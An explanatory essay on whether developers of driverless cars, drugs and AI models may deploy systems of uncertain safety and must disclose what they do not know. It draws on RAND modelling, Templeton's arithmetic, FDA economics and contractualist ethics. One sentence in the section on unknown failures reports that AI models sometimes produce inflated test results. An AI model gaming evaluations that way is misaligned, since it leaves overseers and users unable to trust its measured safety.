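# Whether developers must disclose safety uncertainty before deploying risky systems

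## What does it mean to deploy a system whose safety is uncertain?

Some technologies can kill people, and nobody can measure how often they will do so until many people are exposed to them. Scholars have debated this problem most fully for driverless vehicles, but new medicines, aircraft and AI models raise it too. Developers of such systems have to decide when to release them and what to tell others about what they don't know. Engineers, philosophers and lawyers disagree about both decisions.

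In a roundtable published as Koopman, Kuipers and colleagues' *Ethics, Safety, and Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, described two standards for deciding when to take the human out of the driver's seat. A company could wait until it has great confidence that the machine drives more safely than a person, or it could remove the driver while the machine is still less safe, hoping that it will improve. Widen called the reasoning behind the second standard "losses now, gains later", meaning that the larger benefits early release brings about later justify its extra harm. He thought this looked a lot like using people on the highways as guinea pigs. He also complained that the industry would not say which standard it followed, and cited a securities filing by the self-driving company Aurora as evidence.

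A developer may fall between Widen's two standards, believing that its machine is probably safer than a human driver but lacking the evidence to be confident. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who also took part in the roundtable, would require a wide safety margin to address this. He had said the machine should be 10 to 100 times safer than human drivers, partly because the real world would inevitably be harder than testing had suggested. Others would accept far less. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) criticise an influential 2017 report by Kalra and Groves for popularising the idea that a 10% improvement is enough.

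### Release and disclosure are separate questions

The question of whether a company may release a system is separate from whether it must tell people what it does not know about the system's safety, and the answers can differ.

A company can be justified in releasing a system and still wrong people by concealing what it doesn't know about the system's safety. *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (TechSpot, 2026) reports on an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which found that Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. Another company with the same record might never have tested its cars in a citywide power cut. Releasing them may well be justified, since they crash less than a third as often as people do. But if the company conceals that it hasn't tested them in a power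 cut, it wrongs the people who could have prepared, such as the fire service, which would have no reason to plan for hundreds of stalled cars in its way.

A developer can disclose that a system's safety is uncertain and still be wrong to deploy it. Koopman's *The Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Governance Problem* (2022) describes a hypothetical start-up whose investors will withdraw their money unless it demonstrates a driverless car on a public road by the end of December. The company has no safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its head guesses that there is a five in six chance that nobody will be hurt, and stands to lose about a billion dollars by cancelling. In Koopman's version, the company does not announce the demonstration beforehand. If it did, and also published the odds, its conduct would improve, but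 a cyclist on that street would still face a danger that the company created for its own benefit, without good evidence that the danger was small.

The start-up's event is a deployment, even though the start-up might call it a demonstration. Deploying a system means releasing it for use among people it can harm, beyond closed or supervised testing. A self-driving car is usually considered deployed once it runs without a safety driver, the employee who sits at the wheel ready to take over. Testing can also be fatal, as when an Uber test vehicle killed someone in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Deployment matters because it removes the safeguard meant to catch failures nobody had foreseen.

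### What a developer may not know

Safety uncertainty is what a developer does not know about how often its system will cause harm, how severe the harm will be or whom it will affect. A known hazard is a specific way of causing harm that the developer has identified, so the developer can fix it, warn people about it or keep the system out of situations where it arises. Uncertainty is much harder to act on, and it takes several forms.

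Sometimes developers know how a system can fail but not how often. Cars can kill, for example, but deaths are rare per mile. Koopman and Widen give a figure of about one for every 74 million miles driven in the United States, and when they wrote, robotaxi companies were claiming perhaps one to three million miles each. They thought it might take a hundred times as many miles to learn much about deaths. Waymo has since driven that far. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports the company's own figures of 271 million miles driven by September 2026, with 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had. Injuries are common enough for that comparison to be informative, but at the national average rate, 271 million miles would produce only between three and four deaths. By chance alone, a fleet exactly as dangerous as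 the average would have one death or none about one time in eight, and six or more about one time in six.

Other failures are ones nobody has thought of. Koopman's team found that a commonly used computer vision system had trouble detecting people in yellow raincoats and in the high-visibility vests that road workers wear to be seen. In long stretches of slightly noisy video, the system completely missed people who were obvious to a human viewer. According to Koopman, a system of this type measures how closely an object resembles the people in its training data, so anyone who looks out of the ordinary is at risk. Wheelchair users are another worry, because few appear in randomly sampled footage.

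Before the team made this discovery, no developer could have warned users about yellow raincoats. Once the hazard was known, a developer could collect more pictures of people wearing them. Developers who find one such failure still don't know how many others remain, and Koopman raised the possibility that the number is unknowable.

A system may also have passed its tests under conditions that differ from those in which it is used, a common problem with AI models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), certain faults, such as reliance on outdated information, may appear only in real-world use, so evaluation before release is inadequate for finding them. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, published on the OECD's AI site, adds that models sometimes produce inflated test results.

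In *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record* (2026), Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, told US senators about a real power cut like the one in the earlier example. In December 2025, a power failure knocked out traffic signals in part of San Francisco, and Waymo's cars added to the gridlock because their requests for help overwhelmed the company's remote staff. Waymo had designed for the failure of individual signals but had not considered a somewhat wider outage. A federal advisory committee had warned of almost exactly this problem a year earlier. A developer may therefore be uncertain about a risk that others have already documented, and its ignorance is a weaker excuse if it has not looked for their warnings.

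Finally, a developer may not have settled what "safe enough" means. This differs from the other uncertainties because a company chooses a safety threshold rather than discovering it. Without one, the company could not judge whether to go ahead even if it had perfect data, and outsiders cannot tell how much harm it has decided to accept. Some companies now explain themselves at more length than they did in 2021. Aurora, the target of Widen's complaint, published its *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) before it began driverless operations. The report describes how Aurora handles risk, backup systems and remote assistance.

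### Positive risk balance

The best-known proposed threshold came from Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), a government-appointed panel of lawyers, philosophers, engineers and car executives. It held that the state should not license automated vehicles unless they promised "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving", which it called a positive balance of risks. If the balance was favourable, the commission added, the remaining technologically unavoidable risks did not rule out introducing the vehicles.

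Engineers now usually use "positive risk balance" to mean that a new system causes no more harm overall than what it replaces, in comparable conditions. Widen's first standard amounts to requiring great confidence that the system has achieved this balance. His second standard permits release without that confidence.

The words "in comparable conditions" are important to this definition. Koopman and Widen imagine comparing a new automated car, operating on empty city streets in good weather, with the average human driver. That average includes snow, twilight, dangerous rural roads, drunk drivers and 12-year-old cars. The automated car could easily beat that average and still be less safe than a sober person driving the same car on the same streets. Road type alone makes a large difference. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile on the most dangerous class of road is about five times the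 rate on the safest.

Equipment can distort the comparison too. If every automated car has automatic emergency braking and most older cars do not, the automated fleet may have fewer deaths entirely because of the brakes, even if the computer driver makes each car more dangerous than a human driver would. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. They cite an analysis by Noah Goodall in which early users of one automation feature had an adjusted crash rate 11% higher with the feature on than with it off, although the cars were reportedly still much safer than the national fleet.

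Koopman and Widen consider positive risk balance necessary but not sufficient for public acceptance. Total harm can fall while some group, such as pedestrians, suffers more than before, which they call risk transfer. An accurate figure for overall safety can therefore leave out what a particular person most needs to know.

### Lying, misleading and keeping quiet

A developer that says nothing about its doubts is acting differently from one that denies having any. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as making a statement to another person that one believes to be false, intending that the person believe it. A company that says it tested its cars in snow, knowing it did not, is lying.

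The traditional definition of lying, which requires the speaker to believe the statement is false, fits less well when the speaker does not know whether it is true. Suppose a chief executive announces that the company's cars are safer than human drivers but has no idea whether they are. On the traditional definition, this is not a lie. In *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, the philosopher Thomas Carson uses a broader condition, under which a liar must either believe the statement is false or not believe it is true. The executive could count as a liar under this condition. It also suits this subject better, because overconfidence is the most obvious way to misstate an uncertainty.

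People can also mislead with true statements. After a Cruise robotaxi injured a pedestrian in 2023, the company showed regulators and some journalists a video in which a human hit-and-run driver struck her first. As Smith recounts, Cruise did not show or mention that its car had then dragged her about 20 feet. The footage was genuine but would have given viewers the wrong idea of what had happened. Smith calls this kind of intentional concealment "lying", which is a broader use of the word than the traditional definition allows.

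Widen's example of vague wording was "sufficiently safe", used where a company could have said "much safer than a human driver". No later crash record could prove the vaguer phrase false, and because it fits both of his standards, a reader can't tell which one the company has adopted.

A developer may also say nothing about what it knows. Lycan, in *The morality of deception*, sees no good argument that lying is worse than deceiving someone by implication, but he finds a large, principled difference between both of these and merely not revealing what one knows. He still accepts that silence can deceive in some contexts and be wrong in others. Joseph Ellin, whose view *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* reproduces, counts deliberate withholding as deception when it leads the uninformed person to a false conclusion. The two positions are closer than they look, since much depends on what people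 would reasonably infer from silence. If pedestrians who see a driverless car go by assume that somebody has established that it is safe, a company that knows otherwise and wants them to go on assuming this is deceiving them, whereas if they make no such assumption, it is only withholding information.

Withholding means not passing on safety-relevant information that one has, whether through silence or vague wording. It is distinct from stating a falsehood. A developer can withhold information about uncertainty because it usually knows a good deal about what it doesn't know, including which conditions it never tested, how few miles an estimate is based on, and whether new kinds of failure were still appearing when testing stopped.

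### Who could use the information

People who buy or ride in the system can refuse it, choose a competitor or keep to the conditions in which it has a good record. Their own experience is a poor guide to its safety. Koopman pointed out in the roundtable that a pleasant hour in a driverless car can make people complacent, while it takes tens of millions of hours to establish the reliability that lives depend on. Widen worried about how to describe such a product to buyers, since rules that engineers have written are easier to explain than behaviour that software has learned from data. The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, proposes a public dashboard where people could compare the crash rates of automated and human-driven vehicles under various conditions.

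Bystanders face the system's risks although they neither bought it nor chose to use it. Pedestrians cannot protect themselves from an automated vehicle by declining to ride in it. If informed, they can take more care around the vehicles, press their city or state for restrictions, or oppose the deployment. Widen and Koopman (2023) warned in *Federal Action Is Needed to Maintain Trust in Automated Vehicle Technology* that the public would probably turn against companies that deprived citizens of a voice in their own safety. The German commission held that the public, including people who are not customers, is entitled to information about new technologies and their deployment.

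Bystanders occasionally have a legal advantage over users. In 2019 a driver relying on Tesla's driver assistance system went through a stop sign and hit two people, killing one. According to Smith, the victims could sue only because they were not bound by Tesla's customer contract, which would have forced them into private arbitration.

Regulators, unlike individuals, can demand changes, limit where a system operates or order it off the road. They need much more detail than a dashboard provides, and the Progressive Policy Institute proposes giving them and independent researchers a separate, fuller database. Even that data may come too late for a decision about release, because proving safety directly takes millions of miles of driving. Smith argues that regulators should therefore judge the trustworthiness of the company, which must describe its activities openly, explain why it thinks they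 are reasonably safe and show the public why that explanation is credible. A company that hides its doubts also makes the evidence for that judgement unreliable.

Investors can price the risk of a disaster, insist on better safety management or withdraw their money. They can also make matters worse, as with the December deadline in Koopman's thought experiment. Widen saw a moral hazard, the temptation to take more risk when others bear the losses, because a company short of money may let its finances distort its decisions about advertising and deployment. Still, anyone can read what a company tells investors in a public filing, including the pedestrians who will share the road with its vehicles.

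## What is the case for accepting harm now for larger benefits later?

The reasoning that Widen criticized as "losses now, gains later" has serious defenders. They point out that human drivers kill people every day, so if machines will one day drive more safely, each year of delay means more deaths. Mark Rosekind, then head of the US road safety regulator, made this point in 2016. According to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), he noted that 35,200 people had died on the country's roads the year before and asked how many more would die during the wait for perfect cars. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) treats a version of this as perhaps the strongest argument against research into the ethics of automated vehicles, because anything that slows automation indirectly harms the people who die in the meantime.

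The argument has three premises:

1. Use improves the system. Driverless cars meet situations on public roads that their developers did not think to simulate, and each fault the developers fix makes the whole fleet safer.
2. Earlier release means earlier mass adoption. People take decades to switch to a new kind of car, and they can't start until somebody offers them one.
3. Most of the benefit comes at mass adoption. A small early fleet can kill only so many people, whereas a large, mature one replaces a great deal of dangerous human driving.

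The case for early release is that it saves more lives in total than waiting does, even if the early version kills people whom a later version would not have killed. Whether saving more lives overall makes it right to endanger those people is a separate moral question.

The argument for accepting harm now depends on later improvement only if self-driving cars are more dangerous than human drivers when they are deployed. In that case, mass adoption multiplies the harm unless the cars improve. Cars that are already safer reduce the danger on every mile they take over, even if they never improve. The two best-known calculations differ on whether the cars start out safer than human drivers.

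### The RAND model

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, built a model to estimate the cost of waiting. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, list what a user has to supply:

- how fast driving would grow in a future without automated vehicles
- how much safer ordinary cars would become
- when automated vehicles arrive, and how widely they spread
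- whether they lead people to travel more
- how safe they are at first, and how safe they become
- whether owners can upgrade the cars they already have.

For each year, the model estimates how many people would die in a future with automated vehicles and in one without them. The difference is the number of lives saved or lost.

These inputs interact. Suppose automated cars are 10% safer per mile but so convenient that people travel 12% further. If everyone used them, deaths would rise by about 1%, since 0.90 × 1.12 is about 1.01. The model calculates what follows from the user's assumptions. Kalra and Groves stress that it does not predict how fast the cars will spread or improve.

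They ran 500 scenarios to compare three policies, which allowed consumers to have automated cars once the cars were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* quotes their finding that, in the long term, the 10% policy saved more lives than either stricter policy under every combination of conditions. In the short term, it did so "in nearly all conditions". The difference came to thousands of deaths over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30.

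RAND illustrated the finding with a pair of scenarios for the United States.

| | Release in 2020 | Release in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety at release | 10% safer than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| Cars are nearly perfect by | 2035 | 2040 |
| Automated cars drive 80% of miles by | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Early release saves 520,000 more people in this pair, and much of that gain comes from starting sooner. Fifteen years of public use bring the nearly perfect car forward by only five years, from 2040 to 2035, but the early fleet starts replacing human drivers 20 years earlier. The pair therefore illustrates the premise about adoption better than the premise about learning from use.

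The early cars in this scenario are 10% safer than human drivers when they go on sale, and none of the three policies releases a less safe one. The results therefore don't support Widen's second standard, under which a company removes the driver while the car is still more dangerous than a human driver. The results also depend on somebody knowing how safe the car is. A developer whose car might be 10% safer or 10% more dangerous cannot tell whether the car meets even the most permissive policy. Kalra acknowledged this problem, asking how anyone could know that cars had reached a given level of safety before people used them widely.

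Neither scenario has happened. Consumers could not buy a driverless car in 2020, and companies have mostly offered rides instead. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Boyd and colleagues, 2026) reports that by early 2026 Waymo had opened its service to the public in 10 American cities, and the Chinese company Baidu was running one in Wuhan and other cities.

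Kalra and Groves accepted that waiting might cause no extra deaths if cars could improve rapidly without widespread deployment, but they thought this implausible. Waymo reached its 82% reduction in injury-causing crashes after driving less than a ten-thousandth of the roughly three trillion miles that Americans drive in a year. The 82% figure doesn't cover deaths, or places where Waymo doesn't operate, but it makes rapid improvement with a small fleet look much less implausible than it did in 2017.

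Kalra thought companies should probably release driverless cars at some point between when they are just better than the average driver and when they are nearly perfect. She warned that a backlash after a crash, even one involving a relatively safe car, "could grind the industry to a halt" and so cause the greatest loss of life. RAND disclosed that her husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, a start-up developing autonomous vehicles, and had earlier been a principal engineer on Google's driverless car project. It said that neither he nor the companies had influenced the report, which was peer reviewed and which RAND funded from its supporters' gifts and its own income. The model's inputs are public, so sceptical readers can change them and check whether the conclusion still holds.

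### Releasing a car that is worse than a human driver

Brad Templeton, a software entrepreneur who worked with Google's driverless car team in its early years, argued in 2018 that even "ridiculously reckless" deployment would save an immense number of lives, counting only deaths, as long as it hastened the arrival of mature driverless cars.

Templeton's example is a car 80 times more dangerous than a human driver. He puts human drivers at about one death every 80 million miles, so this car causes one every million miles and kills 100 people over its first 100 million. Its mature successor causes one death every 500 million miles. Over a trillion miles that replace human driving, the mature fleet causes 2,000 deaths where human drivers would have caused 12,500, saving 10,500 lives. Templeton counts that saving again for every year sooner that early release brings the mature fleet.

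The result depends on when the deaths happen. The car is most dangerous while only a few are on the road, and its developers have fixed most of its faults by the time there are millions. Templeton compares this with letting teenagers drive. They are among the worst drivers, but they need practice to become safer adult drivers.

Templeton favours "aggressive development with reasonable prudence", which means accepting risks only when they speed up the work. Companies can often spend money to improve safety without delaying the work. He points out that well-funded companies can afford safety drivers, who probably speed up development because they gather data on the car's mistakes, and he faults Uber for trying to save money on them. He argues that people normally have to justify taking a risk, but when delay leads to this many deaths, they have to justify caution as well.

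### How likely does success have to be?

Templeton accepts that the technology might never become safer than human drivers, in which case the early deaths would have achieved nothing. He does not calculate how likely success has to be, but this is easy to do from his figures.

Human drivers would have caused about one death over the same 100 million miles, so the dangerous car causes about 99 extra deaths. These happen whether or not the plan succeeds. If it succeeds, a trillion mature miles come forward and save 10,500 lives. Where *p* is the chance of success, early release saves lives on average when

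*p* × 10,500 > 99

which means that *p* must be more than about 0.9%. On these figures, a developer with a 1 in 50 chance of success should go ahead.

That test is harder to pass than it looks, because success means that this early release causes a trillion miles of mature driving that otherwise would not have happened. It is not enough for driverless cars to eventually become safe. If a competitor with safety drivers would have reached the same point at the same time, the 99 deaths produced no benefit, however good the technology turned out to be.

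The required chance of success also rises steeply if early release saves less time. Suppose a mature fleet drives a trillion miles a year. Having that fleet a month earlier saves 875 lives, and the plan then needs about an 11% chance of success. Having it a week earlier saves about 200, and the plan needs about a 50% chance. If the gain is only three days, early release kills more people than it saves even if success is certain.

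Templeton assumes that starting later delays full deployment by the same amount. In his illustration, the fleet begins at 0.25% of its final size and doubles every year, so it takes nine or ten years to reach full size whenever it starts. RAND's two scenarios give less support for starting early. In them, a 20-year delay at the start becomes a 10-year delay in reaching 80% of miles, because buyers adopt the nearly perfect cars faster. If a later start can generally make up half the lost time, starting a year earlier brings forward only half a trillion mature miles, and the required chance doubles to about 2%.

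The early death toll may also be higher. If the car had to drive a billion miles before it improved, instead of 100 million, it would cause nearly 1,000 extra deaths, and the plan would need about a 9% chance of success. Templeton expects the death rate to fall throughout those miles as engineers fix faults, which would reduce the number of extra deaths.

A backlash could matter far more than any of this. If early deaths led the public or regulators to delay the mature fleet by a year, another 10,500 people would die. Early release would then save lives overall only if its chance of bringing the fleet forward a year exceeded its chance of delaying it a year by about a percentage point. Uber had to shut down its operations after the death in Tempe, and Templeton says that other companies were affected too. He concludes that someone who cared only about the total number of deaths would worry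 less about the early deaths than about the bad publicity they caused.

So the 99 deaths hardly affect the answer, which depends almost entirely on whether early release speeds up or slows down mass adoption. If early release has a 5% chance of bringing mass adoption forward by a year, the count favours release when the chance of delaying it by a year is 3% and opposes release when that chance is 5%. Developers can't measure either chance to within a percentage point before they release the car.

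### The cost of slow drug approval

Economists have made a similar argument about medicines for half a century. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused deformities in babies in Europe, the US Congress required companies to prove to the Food and Drug Administration that new drugs were effective as well as safe. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, estimated from earlier trends that, without the law, companies would have introduced about 41 drugs with new chemical formulas each year. They actually introduced about 16. Compared with Britain, where the American law did not apply, the United States introduced slightly more new drugs in 1960–61 but only about half as many in 1966–71.

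Peltzman concluded that the fall in the number of new drugs was mostly a real loss to patients, who lost far more from the absence of good drugs than they saved by not buying bad ones. He put the net cost at the equivalent of a 5–10% tax on drug purchases. He measured value to consumers in money and did not examine the law's effect on drug safety in the paper, so his estimate can't be used to work out how many lives were lost or saved because of the law.

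Peltzman could not know which diseases the missing drugs would have treated. Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, avoided this problem by estimating what a six-month delay to the COVID-19 vaccines would have cost the United States. Mulligan assumed that 250,000 people would die in those six months without a vaccine and that a vaccine would prevent 90% of those deaths, saving 225,000 lives. At $2.1 million per life, a value that reflects the age and health of those who died, the loss is $0.47 trillion. A second method, which also counts what people give up to avoid infection, produced totals between $0.68 trillion and $2.05 trillion.

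Mulligan also observed that people without an approved vaccine turned to substitutes that no regulator had tested, such as closing schools and skipping medical appointments. Similarly, most people who can't ride in a driverless car will use one with a human driver.

Neither estimate shows how cautious a regulator should be, which Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) tried to work out in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*. A regulator can approve a drug that does nothing or reject one that works, and for a trial of a given size, reducing one risk increases the other. Regulators conventionally cap the chance of approving a useless drug at 2.5%, whatever the disease. The researchers instead weighted each mistake by how much harm the disease does, and looked for the trial design with the lowest expected harm.

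For pancreatic cancer, the best threshold was between 23.9% and 27.8%, about ten times as permissive as the usual one. For prostate cancer, it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, stricter than usual. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), an earlier version of this work, explains the difference. Only about 1% of patients with the most advanced stage of pancreatic cancer survive for five years, so they lose much less by trying a useless drug than by missing one that works.

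This result supports early deployment less than it might seem to, because people who share the road with a driverless car start from a much lower risk of death than a dying patient does. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016, so the average American had roughly a 1 in 9,000 chance of being one of them. Someone whose risk is that low has a lot to lose from a car 80 times more dangerous than a human driver.

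Even the most permissive approval threshold assumes there has been a controlled trial. Isakov and his colleagues argue about how much evidence approval should require, whereas in Templeton's example the developer releases the car first and gathers the evidence from the public. Drugs also don't improve through use, although doctors learn to use them better. The medical literature therefore supports the claim that delay can be deadly, but offers little evidence about whether use improves a product.

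### Learning from release in AI

AI developers rely much more on the claim that they learn from real-world use. OpenAI calls its approach "iterative deployment" and describes it as a key part of its safety strategy in its safety standards (as saved by the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas in May 2026). It says that releasing models in increments lets it learn from how people use them and make improvements before it releases more powerful ones.

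OpenAI explained its reasons more fully in a statement that the blogger thezvi quotes in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. The company used to think that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, would arrive in a sudden jump from systems that solve toy problems to one that changes the world. On that view, developers could only practise for the jump, so they treated weak systems with more caution than their power warranted. OpenAI therefore initially held back GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of malicious uses. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and believes that developers can make each one safe by studying the one before it. It also says that gradual release gives society time to adapt.

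This argument is more modest than Templeton's. The public would have to accept the faults of a fairly weak system so that the company can avoid worse faults in a powerful one, but would not have to accept a system known to be worse than what it replaces. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* supports part of this argument, since it found that some faults may appear only in real-world use.

The argument also depends on each model resembling the one before it. If a new model can do something dangerous that its predecessor could not, years of experience with the predecessor may not reveal how people will misuse the new ability.

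OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages in September 2026. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the model went first to a limited set of organisations, and paying ChatGPT customers and outside software developers were due to get it "in the coming days". A few days may be enough to catch an obvious fault, but not to learn much about rare ones.

OpenAI was more careful with Astra's strongest hacking abilities, which it limited to a small group of trusted testers. Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated "critical" for cybersecurity, meaning it could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also prevent some agencies and businesses from using the model to strengthen their defences against AI-assisted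 attacks.

Templeton's calculation works partly because cars spread slowly. Somebody has to build each one, so a dangerous early version can't drive a trillion miles in its first year. An AI model, along with any serious fault in it, can reach every subscriber within days of release. An AI developer that wants its early mistakes to be small has to limit access deliberately, for long enough to find them.

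## Is early deployment wrong even if it saves lives overall?

If early release would save more people than it would kill, a utilitarian, who judges actions by the total good they do, would have no objection left. Other moral philosophers would also want to know how the people who die came to be in danger, and whether anyone could justify that danger to them.

Two thought experiments show why the total number of lives saved might not settle the question. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can switch it onto a side track where it will kill one. In the transplant case, a surgeon can save five dying patients by killing a healthy one and giving them the organs. Either act would save five people and kill one, yet most people think the bystander may turn the trolley, and hardly anyone thinks the surgeon may kill the patient. *Machine Ethics and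 Automated Vehicles* notes that people even respond differently to the trolley problem if they have to push someone onto the track instead of throwing a switch.

A common explanation is that the surgeon uses the victim and the bystander does not. The surgeon's plan requires the healthy patient's body, so the other five patients would die if that patient escaped, whereas the five on the main track would still live if the person on the side track jumped clear.

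Early release resembles the trolley problem in this respect. The developer doesn't need anybody to die, and its plan would go better if nobody did. Unlike the surgeon, it also doesn't pick out a victim. But it does need people on the streets, because if every pedestrian and cyclist stayed at home, the cars would not meet the situations that the developer hopes to learn from. The developer therefore uses people's exposure to danger, though not their deaths, as a means to its end.

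Using the public to test a driverless car is hard to condemn when the danger is tiny. Learner drivers also practise among strangers who never agreed to it. Such testing is much harder to defend when the developer could learn the same things with a safety driver on board, because people then die so that the company can save money or time.

The bystander also did not start the trolley and gains nothing by turning it, whereas the developer puts the dangerous cars on the road and hopes to profit from them. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks such facts belong in any moral judgement about risk. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), he argues that it makes a moral difference whether someone risks their own life or somebody else's to earn themselves a fortune.

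### Justifying a risk to each person

In both thought experiments, everyone knows who will die, whereas early release gives many people a small chance of death. Contractualist philosophers have thought hardest about whether one can justify this to each person put at risk. They follow T. M. Scanlon in holding that an action is right only if it is justifiable to everyone it affects.

Contractualists compare people's complaints one at a time and refuse to add them up. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, gives the example of a choice between saving Ann from a terminal illness and sparing other people a mild headache. A contractualist saves Ann no matter how many people would have headaches, because none of them has a complaint as strong as hers.

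Contractualists disagree about how to weigh individual complaints about risk. On the ex ante view, the strength of a person's complaint depends on their chances of benefit and harm beforehand. On the ex post view, it depends on what eventually happens to someone, even if nobody can yet identify that person.

Johann Frick, the best-known defender of the ex ante view, developed it at length in *Contractualism and social risk* (Frick 2015). Rüger recounts Frick's main example, in which a virus will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine. One vaccine is certain to save every child but permanently paralyses one of each child's legs. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of perfect health and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 children will probably die.

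Frick would choose the risky vaccine, and argues for it by considering one child at a time. Suppose a life in full health is worth 10 to a child, a life with a paralysed leg is worth 8, and death is worth 0. The safe vaccine then has an expected value of 8, and the risky one has an expected value of 0.999 × 10, or 9.99. Anyone who cared only about this child would choose the risky vaccine, and the same is true of every other child. We could tell each child, including those who would later die, that we had done what was best for them given what we knew.

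An ex post contractualist would choose the vaccine that paralyses a leg over the risky one. At least one child is practically certain to die from the risky vaccine, and that child will have a far stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg.

### A city with 20 extra deaths a year

The two views can be applied to an imaginary city of two million people where an early driverless fleet causes 20 extra deaths a year. Each resident's extra risk is 1 in 100,000 a year, which is small compared with the average American's existing risk of roughly 1 in 9,000 of dying on the road. If the fleet stays this dangerous for three years, and early release makes a mature fleet that saves 100 lives a year available one year sooner, early release kills 60 people and saves 100.

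For someone who lives in the city throughout, early release adds a 3 in 100,000 chance of death and removes a 5 in 100,000 chance. If everyone is in that position, everyone has reason to accept early release, and it is permissible on Frick's view.

The ex post view would forbid early release if the only benefit were cheaper taxi rides, because 60 people will die and no passenger loses anything comparable to a life by waiting. But in this example, waiting also kills people. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, discusses a similar case, in which speeding ambulances will kill one person but making them obey normal traffic rules will kill two. One death on each side cancels out, and the second death under the stricter rule breaks the tie. Not all contractualists accept this reasoning, but those who do could permit early release in the city.

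Developers could not count every benefit, though. Endörfer thinks it would be wrong for ambulances to run red lights to deliver medicine for a cold, because a cold is not comparable to a death. For the same reason, a developer could weigh future lives saved against the 60 deaths, but not its passengers' convenience.

The two views also differ on what the developer owes people it injures. Endörfer imagines ten million people who live under flight paths and never fly, each with a one in a million chance of serious injury from falling debris. An airline could pay $500,000 to each person hurt, or pay everyone 50 cents in advance and the injured nothing more. On the ex ante view, which judges the schemes by people's chances beforehand, the two are equally good, and the second is better if the advance payment rises to a dollar. Endörfer considers it callous to tell a farmer who has lost an arm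 that a dollar was enough compensation, and concludes that the ex ante view is mistaken. No payment can compensate the dead, but a developer that followed the ex post view would compensate the injured in full.

### People who bear the risk and miss the benefit

In a real city, people come and go. Some will be exposed to the early fleet and never see the mature one.

| Resident | Added risk from the early fleet | Risk removed by the mature fleet | Overall effect of early release |
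|---|---|---|---|
| Lives there throughout | 3 in 100,000 | 5 in 100,000 | Gains 2 in 100,000 |
| Leaves after the three dangerous years | 3 in 100,000 | None | Loses 3 in 100,000 |
| Arrives after the dangerous years | None | 5 in 100,000 | Gains 5 in 100,000 |

Someone who is present for all three dangerous years benefits overall only if they have more than a 60% chance of still being there when the mature fleet arrives. If the fleet is ten years away, an 85-year-old probably won't be there. People who never ride in the cars can still benefit because safer cars are less likely to run them over, unlike the people under Endörfer's flight paths, who get nothing from aviation.

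The ex ante view gives strange results when people live in the city at different times. Suppose that everyone lives there throughout except one foreign student, who leaves after three years. Early release lowers the student's chance of survival by 3 in 100,000, while waiting lowers nobody else's by more than 2 in 100,000. The student has the strongest complaint, so early release is wrong on this view, even though it saves a net 40 lives. If a family will also arrive just after the dangerous years and would lose 5 in 100,000 by waiting, early release is right again. It is hard to believe that one student or one family should decide the matter, but contractualists who refuse to add up complaints have difficulty avoiding that conclusion.

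Rüger raises a different objection, that the ex ante view makes too much depend on ignorance. In Rüger's example, a villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. He will shoot either at the one box made of ordinary glass, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, whose heavy glass will stop the bullets but whose occupants will be permanently disfigured. Disfigurement reduces the value of a life from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, every contractualist will tell you to save Zeta.

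If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the ordinary one. Letting the villain kill whoever is in that box is then worth about 9.62 to each hostage, and the other option about 9.52, so on Frick's view you should let the villain kill that person. Rüger cannot see why making the boxes opaque should change what is right.

Developers are often in a similar position. Before anyone knew that a common vision system had trouble detecting people in yellow raincoats, a developer could have regarded the risk as a small one shared by all pedestrians. Once this was known, people in yellow raincoats had a much stronger complaint. If the strength of a complaint depends on what the developer knows, a developer can weaken complaints by not running the tests that would show who is most at risk.

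Frick has a partial answer. According to Rüger, Frick would allow a vaccine that is bound to fail for some unidentified children if identifying them would be very expensive. The justification to each child depends on there being "justifiable limits" on what we should spend to learn more about their case. A developer that skipped a cheap test could not offer that justification to the people it endangered.

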